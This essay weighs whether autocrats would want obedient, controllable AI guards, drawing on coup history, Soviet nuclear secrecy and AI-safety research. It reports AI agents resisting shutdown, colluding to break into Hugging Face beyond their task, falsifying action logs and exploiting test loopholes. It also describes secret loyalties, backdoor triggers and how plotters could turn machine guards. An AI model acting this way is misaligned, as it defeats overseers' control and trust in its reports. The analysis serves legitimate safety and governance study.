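Obedience depends partly on what the ruler has ordered. Honecker had told his officials to prevent riots from the start, and his commanders in Leipzig decided they could not. A machine guard with the same order would have had to work out how much force to use against 70,000 peaceful people. It might have waited for Honecker to decide, but Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* notes that he was not available that evening. A guard that takes orders from one man cannot go beyond its existing orders while he is ill, asleep or out of reach, unless he has authorised it to act without him, in which case he depends on its judgement much as he depended on his generals'.

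AI may also have aims that its developers did not intend. Forethought considers a leader who seizes power with AI that only pretends to share his goals. His coup might succeed until the AI takes power from him. An autocrat who had dismissed his soldiers would face the same risk, with nobody left to send against the AI. The case for obedient AI therefore depends on solving this problem, which is why Harari warns dictators against AI.

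Testing would help, and machines are in some respects easier to test than people. A ruler cannot test a regiment in a thousand simulated uprisings, but his engineers could test a copy of the guard's software that way. The tests would still have to be realistic enough for the results to hold in a real uprising. Rehearsal does not guarantee that, since the East German police had rehearsed their operation too. The engineers might also miss a hidden loyalty in the software, or might have put it there themselves.

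Mistakes in testing could do a ruler more harm with AI than with human troops. People fail unevenly. In Leipzig, one militia battalion came at full strength while other units were half empty, and a ruler can sometimes survive with the men who do turn up. Machines that run the same software are more likely to share a fault, so a whole guard could fail at once.

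## The case that rulers are natural supporters of controllable AI

Some people expect autocrats to support controllable AI, meaning AI that its authorised operators can direct, correct and switch off. They expect this even of autocrats who don't care about humanity, because a ruler who fears AI needs a way to switch it off, and a ruler who wants it as a guard needs it to follow orders.

The argument is that a ruler values staying in power above almost everything else, and AI that nobody controls could take that power from him. So he should pay for research on keeping AI controllable, restrict systems that aren't, and make agreements with his rivals to do the same.

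CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said that even without the United States, the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI "because they want to be in control".

Tegmark supports this with a story about Elon Musk. According to Butts's *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*, Musk said he warned senior Chinese leaders in May 2023 that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power. Tegmark says the warning got a strong reaction and that China issued its first AI regulations within a month. But the regulator had already published draft rules for generative AI that April, and Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their algorithms since 2022,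 according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The warning may have impressed the people who heard it, but it cannot explain rules that were already drafted or in force.

### What Chinese leaders and scholars say

In *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (August 2024), The Economist asked whether China's leader, Xi Jinping, expected AI to bring catastrophe. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had warned him of the danger in person the previous summer, and China's elite was split on the question. The same month, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) saw "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks.

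In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that put China close to the best in the world. Party leaders became more confident. They invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings and urged local governments to adopt AI faster, according to Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). But they still talked about safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* quotes Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top committee, as saying "if the braking system isn't under control, you can't step on the accelerator". In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

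In September 2026, the heads of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and Chinese experts rejected the idea. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first. He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits of their design, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese experts reject Western calls to slow AI"). Eric Xu of Huawei suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks Americans were debating, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The same article reports that Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering". Xi appears to want strong controls on AI but has shown no wish to slow its development.

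Chinese scholars who favour international limits argue that all countries share the danger. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a meeting at the US Capitol in spring 2026 that nobody has a proven way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said there that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* gives both men's remarks in full, and neither man says that the party should fear for its rule. A scholar in Beijing could hardly say so in public, so we can infer little from their silence about what the leadership thinks. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, report that they discussed loss of control with Chinese officials and researchers that April and found a basis for talks, but they do not say what the officials told them.

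The argument from self-interest therefore comes mainly from foreigners. In the Korea Times article, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke says that Xi's "self-interest in maintaining order" offers a shrinking opportunity for cooperation. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, did write in September 2026 that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security", according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). But he worries mostly about enemies who use AI to spread rumours, steal secrets and attack computer systems, and better control over China's own AI would not stop them.

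### Which humans are in control?

Xi's phrase "human control" could mean that the ruler controls the operators (the companies, engineers and officers who run the AI), that the operators control the system, or that society controls the ruler through courts, elections, the press or the threat of revolt. A ruler's wish to survive gives him a reason to want control over the operators, and usually to want them to control the system, but no reason to let society control him.

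Much of the technical work on controlling AI serves both the ruler and the engineers. Engineers log who gave the system which instructions so they can trace malfunctions. The ruler can use the same log to check whether his security chief has been giving it secret orders. Tests for hidden loyalties protect him from a treacherous supplier and may also uncover aims that nobody meant the system to have. According to The Straits Times, Chinese regulators issued guidelines in May 2026 that require developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

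Both also need a shutdown command that works. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script that was meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites the result. The test was contrived, and newer models have long overtaken o3, but no ruler would want an AI guard that resisted even 7 in 100 shutdown orders.

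Rulers and engineers may still disagree about who should hold the off switch. Engineers would want several people in different places to be able to use it, but a ruler who fears a coup would worry that any of them could disable his AI guard during one. Yet if he held the only switch, nobody else could stop a system that had deceived him.

### Where the ruler's interest works against safety

An engineer who reports losing control of a system is reporting his own failure, and a suspicious regime may call it sabotage. Xue says that Chinese regulators try to work with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. That should encourage people to report small problems. But loss of control is a clear danger, so regulators may still punish heavily in the cases where the ruler most needs honest reports.

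Independent auditors could find what the operators hide. Zeng told the Capitol meeting that scientists need "a very independent role" so that they can tell the truth. According to The Straits Times, China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has proposed. An autocrat has good reason to hesitate, because auditors who understand the weaknesses of his AI guard could sell that knowledge to a plotter, and if they are truly independent he cannot easily silence them. He could set two teams of auditors against each other, as Saddam Hussein did with his security agencies, but neither would want to tell him that a project he had ordered was unsafe.

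Checking for political censorship also takes testers' attention away from safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told The Star that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection, while California requires companies to plan for AI that exceeds human control. Training a model to give politically approved answers may also make deception harder to detect. One way to detect it is to look for gaps between what a model has learned and the answers it gives, and political training creates such gaps on purpose. American developers also train their models to avoid certain subjects, but a refusal is easier to recognise than a false answer.

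The public has little power to correct any of this. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds that the AI governance system China promotes abroad emphasises state control and gives little attention to nongovernmental groups. Lawfare points out that Chinese people can discuss scams and lost jobs, but that it would be hard for open opposition to AI itself to emerge. Censorship is one reason for the quiet, and enthusiasm is another. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) describes pride and excitement over a new Chinese video generator that frightened many people in Hollywood.

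### What Soviet secrecy did to nuclear safety

The Soviet nuclear industry gives some idea of how these interests work in practice. Its leaders badly wanted to control their reactors and plutonium plants, and were as determined to control what people knew about these facilities.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the secret Mayak plutonium works in the Urals. Its cooling had failed, and poor instruments gave the staff too little warning. The disaster is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because the closed city that served the plant did not appear on maps. The authorities moved roughly a thousand people out of the nearest villages within about ten days, and more than 9,000 others over the next two years, without explaining why. A regional newspaper told readers that the glow in the sky was the northern lights. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in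 1989.

This secrecy mainly harmed the villagers, some of whom kept living and eating on contaminated land for months. The responsible ministry knew what had happened and could make its other tanks safer without telling the public. Kyshtym shows that a regime can improve its control over a dangerous technology without society learning anything, and a ruler might consider that a success.

Secrecy also kept information from the operators at Chernobyl. The plant used a Soviet design called the RBMK, in which steam forming in the cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction. On 30 November 1975, part of the first large RBMK, near Leningrad, overheated during a restart, damaging its fuel. The incident showed how unstable the design could be, and investigators recommended changes. But the ministry that ran the Leningrad plant did not share the lessons with operators elsewhere, including those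 at Chernobyl, which belonged to a different ministry.

In 1983, tests at the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania showed that lowering the control rods from their highest position could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The designers told other plants and promised restrictions, but the restrictions never reached the operating instructions. On 26 April 1986, the Chernobyl crew pressed the emergency shutdown button without knowing that it could increase the power. This effect probably contributed to the surge that destroyed the reactor. Soviet officials blamed the crew. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted that account in 1986, but in 1992 they gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

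No Soviet leader wanted a reactor that could explode when operators tried to shut it down. But the secrecy and divided ministries that helped the leadership manage its experts also kept those experts from controlling the reactor. An AI guard could pose the same danger if its shutdown command were faulty and only its designers knew.

Open societies hide faults too. Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared that publishing it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the report stayed secret until 1988. American intelligence knew about the Kyshtym accident by the early 1960s and did not disclose it either.

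The closest parallel to Chernobyl is the American accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that other crews might do the same. The company had still not sent its customers new instructions in March 1979, when a crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake and about half the reactor core melted. A free press and private ownership did not get the warning to the crew in time, but they made more difference after the accident. A presidential commission published the story of the ignored warning within seven months, while Soviet officials were still blaming the Chernobyl crew years later.

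A model built for a ruler's bodyguard would not get the outside scrutiny that some other AI systems get. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face was a separate company that could investigate the break-in and talk about it. Outsiders can examine some Chinese models too. Anyone can download Kimi K3, made by China's Moonshot AI, and the Korea Times reports that a US company, Frontier Security, caught it exploiting a loophole in the closed environment used to test it.

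### How much would a ruler give up for control?

A ruler who fully understands that AI guards might escape his control may still decide to use them. Suppose he has a 5 percent chance of losing power each year, and AI guards would cut it to 2 percent. His chance of lasting ten years would rise from 60 to 82 percent. If he cares only about lasting that long, he should accept up to a 27 percent chance that the AI escapes control and removes him. A safer ruler, whose yearly risk would fall from 1 percent to half a percent, should accept only about 5 percent. These figures are invented, but they show a weakness in the argument from self-interest, because the least secure rulers gain the most from AI guards and so have reason to be the least careful. Losing power to an AI is no worse for such a ruler than losing it to a general, though it could be far worse for everyone else.

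Competition also tempts rulers to build AI they may not be able to control. The South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, an early column, argues that Beijing must try to win the race for superintelligence even if it might create something it cannot control, because other countries are trying too. The forum essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* predicts that a Chinese lead would mean less work on preventing an AI takeover, because fewer people in China seem to understand the risk and a narrow lead would make China and the United States race. The second reason also applies to an equally narrow American lead.

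A ruler who wants controllable AI at home might still welcome faulty AI abroad, or even encourage it, if it could embarrass a rival government or disrupt its economy. This makes sense for rumours and scams, whose effects he can hope to keep outside his borders. It is a poor strategy for AI that escapes its operators, because it could copy itself to computers in his own country. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that Chinese and American experts increasingly consider some risks "simply too large for any country to handle independently". A self-interested ruler should therefore want his rivals to control their most dangerous systems, even if he hopes their ordinary ones fail.

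Dodge and Hochberg think that China would sign limits on AI in order to cheat. They argue that American law would force American companies to comply, while the party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that slowing everyone else helps a country that is behind. If they are right, Beijing should have welcomed the American calls for a slowdown in 2026, but it didn't. That is imperfect evidence against them, because Anthropic's chief executive had proposed coordination among democracies, which would leave China out.

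The article makes a stronger case about verification, in a section it credits largely to the AI model Claude. AI use is harder to verify than missile numbers because the same model can switch within hours from drafting a legal brief to drafting a cyber attack. A coup-proofed regime also has its own reason to keep inspectors out. To check who can give the ruler's AI orders, they would have to learn how he protects himself, and a foreign government or a plotter could use that knowledge. The fear is reasonable, since American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* likewise concludes that one proposed treaty on superintelligence makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

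An autocrat is therefore likely to give the most support to research and to controls that he runs himself, and the least to limits that foreigners can check. The US treasury secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

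A smaller agreement might require less of him. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, proposes a channel through which the two countries could quickly establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction is real, faked or spreading. Neither would have to open its command system to inspectors, but both would have to answer each other's calls. Beijing declined the Pentagon's call during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, according to The Korea Times.

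## Whether machine guards end the coup problem or move it to those who run them

An autocrat who replaced his soldiers with machines would still need people to build them, update their software and hold the passwords, even if he trusted only the controls he ran himself. Whether he should want such a guard depends largely on whether these people, and the machines themselves, would threaten him less than his generals do now.

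Forethought points out that plotters today have to persuade soldiers to cooperate, and that fully automated forces would remove this obstacle. Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders is a problem for a ruler who wants them to shoot at a crowd, but it also protects him from a general who wants them to storm the palace. Machines loyal only to the ruler would ignore the general's orders, but if the general managed to change whom they obey, he would not have to persuade any of them.

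### Who could turn the guard against its owner

Developers can change the system before the ruler sees it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry especially about company executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the model and its training data and attract less attention.

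Developers may also have better AI than the regime they supply. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps without ever releasing them, and warn that power could build up undetected inside those companies. A security service that inspects its machine guards with older tools could then miss what a supplier with more advanced tools has built into them.

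Once a machine guard is in service, its maintainers can change it with every update. To help a plotter, they may only have to make it do nothing for a few hours, because a few battalions may then be enough to take the capital. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage that only makes a system worse at its job is relatively easy to find, because performance tests reveal it. But if the fault first appears on the night of the coup, there is no time to run those tests.

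People who hold valid credentials, such as a security chief or the officer on duty, can turn the guard against the ruler without altering anything, by giving an order that passes as genuine. An intruder who steals those credentials, or finds a way around them, can do the same from another country. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about threats to the American government, consider foreign states the most likely attackers, and a ruler with powerful enemies abroad has at least as much reason to worry about them.

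Intruders might be able to stage a coup without taking control of any weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of officers hacks the AI system that most of the army relies on for advice. They use it to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters need the rest of the government to accept the result, so false news from a system the army trusts might help them as much as tanks would.

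The system might also act against its owner because of aims its developers never intended. Human armies also have disloyal officers, corrupt suppliers and foreign spies, but they don't face the risk that their weapons will pursue aims of their own.

### Hidden loyalties and how well auditors find them

Like a spy, an AI system with a hidden loyalty secretly serves someone other than its apparent master. That could be a foreign state or a company executive, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026). If the system guards an autocrat, it could also be the autocrat's brother.

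Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes hidden loyalties by how many situations trigger them and how much the system decides for itself. The simplest kind does one fixed thing in response to one signal. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular marking and then fails to attack. Plotters could put that marking on their vehicles, which would be enough for a coup. Banerjee and Aarne consider simple forms of this technically feasible already.

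The most advanced kind of secretly loyal model would look for opportunities to help its real master over months or years, without needing a signal. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to. Kwon and colleagues mention a leading model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used system can give one person's opinions special weight, though it falls far short of a plot.

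Auditors can find some hidden behaviour, though not reliably enough to reassure a ruler. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. For some models, this was loyalty to a country. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. That tool raised the figure above 80 percent on the models easiest to audit but made little difference on the hardest.

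The investigator also knew that every model was hiding something. A ruler's auditors would not know whether the guard was hiding anything, so they would have to decide when to stop looking and how to handle false alarms. If they wrongly reported that the guard served the security chief, the ruler might arrest a loyal man and make him an enemy.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who questioned small models from outside found no secret loyalties unless they knew whom the loyalty served, and then succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts. Checks on the training data did better. A ruler who builds his own guard can demand that data, but one who buys from abroad may only be able to question the finished product.

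### Do today's systems stay within their instructions?

A guard can ignore its orders without serving anyone else. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, and some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack.

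Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and went through about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

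Some of the details would worry a ruler. When the attack started, 533 agents had already been exchanging messages for some hours, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Nobody had bribed them or given them a grievance. For part of the time, a single agent handed out about a tenth of all the work assignments. Others acted as recruiters, pressing agents with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group.

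Agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials, aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but could not rule out having missed larger ones. A ruler who relies on logs to learn who gave his guard its orders would need a copy that the guard could not reach.

Still, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to take power. They had been assigned to break into software, so attacking a company was closer to their task than a coup would be to a guard's. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never took part in the exchange of messages, though many may not have come across it. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model involved, and they read most of the material using AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope did not cover whether the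 agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident is therefore better evidence about the agents' obedience than about their ambition. Large numbers of agents can deviate from their instructions together when this seems to help with a task, which is a serious fault in a guard even if it has no wish to rule.

The problem seems to extend beyond one test. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the break-in to its own systems continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues report both statements but did not investigate them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee agents will not gather in swarms and escape their test environments.

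### An example with invented numbers

Human guards are unreliable too, so a ruler deciding whether to keep them would have to compare them with machine guards. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate that comparison.

Suppose an autocrat with human guards has a 3 percent chance each year of falling to a coup. He also faces a 10 percent chance of an uprising, in which his guards would defend him 80 percent of the time. His chance of being removed by an uprising is therefore 2 percent (10 percent × 20 percent), and his chance of surviving the year is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95.1 percent.

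Machine guards defend the autocrat in 99 percent of uprisings, which cuts the yearly chance that an uprising removes him to 0.1 percent. If *s* is the yearly chance that someone or something seizes the machines, and a seizure always removes him, he survives the year with a probability of (1 − *s*) × 0.999. This exceeds 95.1 percent only if *s* is below about 4.8 percent.

Most of that 4.8 percent is the coup risk he already had. Better defence against uprisings adds less than two percentage points, and even machines that never failed during an uprising would raise the limit only to 4.9 percent. If the yearly chance of an uprising were only 1 percent, the limit would fall to 3.2 percent. This ruler should care much more about who can take over the machines than about whether they will shoot.

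Harari in effect believes that *s* is high, while those who expect rulers to want obedient AI believe that somebody can make it low. Neither side has a track record to consult, because no state has yet relied on an automated guard. A ruler can, however, study decades of coups, including many in countries like his own. He may reasonably prefer a 3 percent risk that he understands to one that his engineers tell him is 1 percent.

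### Two guards that fail together

Rulers who distrust one army have often created another, and they could do the same with machines. Forethought recommends that governments develop military AI through several independent projects and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat would probably use several suppliers and limit how much of the military AI anyone else controls, but not limit his own control.

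Suppose each supplier's machines have a 10 percent chance each year of being turned against the ruler. A guard from one supplier would then be more dangerous to him than the human guards in the example. If he uses two suppliers and a plotter has to turn both, the yearly risk falls to 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, provided the two failures are independent.

If the failures are correlated, the chance that both suppliers fail is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that each one fails and *r* is the correlation, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always come together. With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.5, that chance is 5.5 percent. Once a plotter has turned one supplier's machines, the chance that the other's are turned as well is 55 percent. Two suppliers are safer than the human guards only if the correlation is below about 0.43.

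| Guard | Yearly chance of a coup or seizure | Ruler survives one year | Ruler survives ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human guards | 3% | 95.1% | 60% |
| Machines from one supplier | 10% | 89.9% | 35% |
| Two suppliers, plotter needs both, independent | 1% | 98.9% | 90% |
| Two suppliers, plotter needs both, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.4% | 56% |
| Two suppliers, either is enough, independent | 19% | 80.9% | 12% |

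The last row covers the case where a plotter can seize power with just one supplier's machines, as he might whenever the other force stands aside. A second supplier then gives him another way in, so the ruler has to make sure that each force can and will stop the other. Even then, if the failures are independent, there is an 18 percent chance each year that somebody turns exactly one force against the ruler, who may then face a battle in his capital. De Bruin found the same drawback in human counterweights.

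Two suppliers can easily share a weakness. If both start from the same publicly available model, both guards may have its faults. A flaw in shared chips affects both, and an engineer who has worked for both companies may know how to get into either system. Forethought adds that if one AI project is far ahead, its systems may design most of a country's military AI and reuse the same software, so a few vulnerabilities could compromise most of it.

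This problem can arise when the army and the palace guard each buy the best model on the market, because they may well buy the same one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that decision-makers can each have good reason to adopt the same scoring rule and still do worse overall than they would with less accurate but independent judgements. The ruler might therefore be safer if one of the two forces used the second-best model.

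Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when both company and architecture differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures as possible reasons.

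*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) objects that models may agree because some questions are easy for all of them and others hard. A ruler whose two guards fail on the same night loses both whatever the cause, but the cause does affect the remedy. A model trained on different data might avoid a mistake that comes from shared data, but it would probably not help with a situation that is hard for every model, such as a huge peaceful crowd that hides a few armed men.

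These correlations are not estimates of *r* in the example, because they measure wrong answers, and a plotter who bribes an engineer at one company would still have to bribe one at the other. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* similarly argues that hidden loyalties are unlikely to occur in several companies' models at once, because one person would have to get into every company. Models from different companies could therefore check one another. But every company faces the same difficulty in training out aims that nobody intended, so if one fails, the others may fail too.

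Counterbalancing should therefore work better against a traitor than against a fault in the technology. But an autocracy could lose even this advantage if the same security chief approves both suppliers and holds the passwords to both systems. Saddam Hussein had his agencies report to him separately. A ruler with two machine guards would also need separate inspectors, data centres and update channels.

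Having many machines gives a ruler little protection against a fault they all share. Human plotters have to approach officers one by one, and any of them may report the plot. If a plotter needs twenty officers and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting him, he has only a 36 percent chance of approaching them all without being reported. A software fault is present in every copy from the start, so a plotter who knows how to use it can turn ten thousand machines against the ruler as easily as ten. The copies that attacked Hugging Face had to find one another and exchange messages, but fear of informers does not seem to have slowed them much.

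### Are a few engineers easier to watch?

A ruler could answer that he would rather watch a few engineers than an army. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons to agree, including the small number of suspects. It estimates that about 25 people, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, are high-priority suspects as beneficiaries of an AI's hidden loyalty, and that including all technical insiders raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. Saddam's Military Security Service alone had 5,000 men, enough to assign at least two to each person on the longer list.

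The essay also expects that plotters will need AI to do the technical work and will have to tell it what they want in plain language. Investigators could then read what people write to the AI without having to understand everything it does. Catching one plotter would end his attempts, at least if no foreign state backs him. The ruler could also tell his auditors which names to test the guard for, and Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this would help somewhat.

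But closer surveillance has to make up for the conspiracy being smaller. In the example with twenty officers, the plotter had a 36 percent chance of staying undetected. If he needs only two engineers, and each is as likely to report him as an officer was, his chance rises to 90 percent. To bring it back to 36 percent, the ruler would have to raise the risk of detection in each conversation from 5 to 40 percent. That would be hard, though it might be possible if he watches the engineers day and night.

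The ruler's agents may also not understand what they see. They would know to report an officer copying the palace's floor plans, but only another engineer could tell whether a change to the guard's software was part of the job. Rulers have found scientists hard to supervise for the same reason. Executives are even harder to supervise because they can approve their own exceptions. And if AI does most of the development, as Forethought expects, there will be fewer colleagues who might notice something and report it.

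Whoever reads the logs also gains power, because he knows what the ruler has asked the guard to do and can decide which suspicious messages to pass on. A ruler who reads all the logs himself will have little time for anything else, and if he lets an AI system summarise them, he has to trust that system as well.

The loyalty-competence trade-off also applies to the engineers. The ruler needs people who can find a loyalty hidden in the machines, and they could probably hide one too. McMahon and Slantchev's solution for generals was to hire the best one available and give him fewer troops. This is harder with an engineer who can update the whole guard, because the access he needs for his job gives him control of every machine. The ruler can require two or three people to approve each change, but then he has to keep them from trusting one another enough to conspire.

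Engineers would struggle to seize power themselves, because few people would obey them if they announced that they had taken over the country. They would still have to win over the ministries, the provinces and foreign creditors. An engineer who wanted to profit from his access would probably sell it to someone well known who already had followers, such as a general or a relative of the ruler. Machine guards would make the general less dangerous on his own, because he would no longer have an army to bring with him. The ruler's police would have to concentrate on keeping him away from the engineers.

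## Whether rulers have refused technologies that threatened their power

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that the emperors of Russia and Austria held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century because they expected industry to create the people who would overthrow them.

Emperors also had good reasons to want industry, since richer subjects pay more tax and have less cause to rebel. A ruler who was sure of keeping his throne would accept anything that made the country richer. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the resistance by what they call the political replacement effect, in which a ruler blocks a useful change if it makes him easier to replace. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate him afterwards, because whoever takes power has no reason to keep the promise.

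A new technology can weaken a ruler by enriching a rival class, such as factory owners. It can also upset his security arrangements, because he has stationed his troops in the regions he knows to be dangerous, and after an upheaval he no longer knows where to put them. Similarly, an autocrat who has spent years learning which officers to watch would no longer know which ones to watch.

### Who refuses in the model

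In the model, the technology is free and multiplies output by α > 1. The ruler's advantage over a challenger is μ. When μ is zero, people would accept a challenger as readily as the ruler, so political competition is fierce. As μ rises, he becomes harder to replace. If he refuses the technology, his advantage is γμ, where γ is at least 1 and measures how much adopting the technology would weaken his hold on power.

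People also know that any new ruler would adopt the technology, so refusing it gives them a reason to replace him. He keeps power with probability 1/2 + μ if he adopts and 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1) if he refuses, with both figures limited to between 0 and 1. Adopting also multiplies his future revenue by α. He therefore adopts when

α × (1/2 + μ) ≥ 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose the technology raises output by 10 percent and the ruler's advantage is three times as large without it. (These numbers are invented.)

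| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he refuses | Value of adopting and of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.55 and 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.77 and 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.35 | 85% | 100% | 0.94 and 1.00 | Refuses |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.05 and 1.00 | Adopts |

A ruler with no advantage over his rivals adopts a new technology because he would probably lose office if he didn't. A very secure ruler adopts it because he risks little and gains revenue. The rulers in between refuse it because it could destroy a hold on power worth protecting.

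Foreign enemies make refusal less attractive, because refusing the technology leaves the country poorer and easier to invade. Suppose the ruler has a 50 percent chance of escaping invasion if he refuses and a 55 percent chance if he adopts. The ruler with an advantage of 0.35 now adopts. He is still slightly more likely to keep power by refusing (50 percent against 47), but the extra revenue from adopting outweighs that difference. The ruler with an advantage of 0.2 still refuses, so an outside threat leads only some rulers to adopt.

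Rulers are also more likely to refuse a technology when power brings them income that the technology would not increase, such as rent from land worked by serfs. An educated workforce makes refusal less likely because educated workers make industry more profitable.

Acemoglu and Robinson use these results to explain why countries industrialised at different times. Britain's landowners, and later Germany's, felt secure enough to let industry grow. The rulers of Russia and Austria were less secure and had more to lose. Russia's changed course only after defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56, and Austria's only after the revolution of 1848. Acemoglu and Robinson call this reading of history "necessarily speculative". Nobody has measured μ for these rulers, and it is easy to judge a ruler insecure once we know that he refused something.

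### Two emperors and their railways

Francis I of Austria, who died in 1835, is an example of a ruler who refused a technology because he feared it would threaten his power. The historian Jerome Blum wrote in 1943 that Francis refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria's first railway was reportedly not built until after his death.

Austria under Emperor Francis I did not refuse railways, according to Klein (1964), in *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich* (roughly, "On the beginnings of railway building in Austria"). In September 1824 the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner received a licence for a horse-drawn railway between Bohemia and the Danube. Francis and his wife travelled on the line from Budweis to Linz shortly before it opened in full in August 1832.

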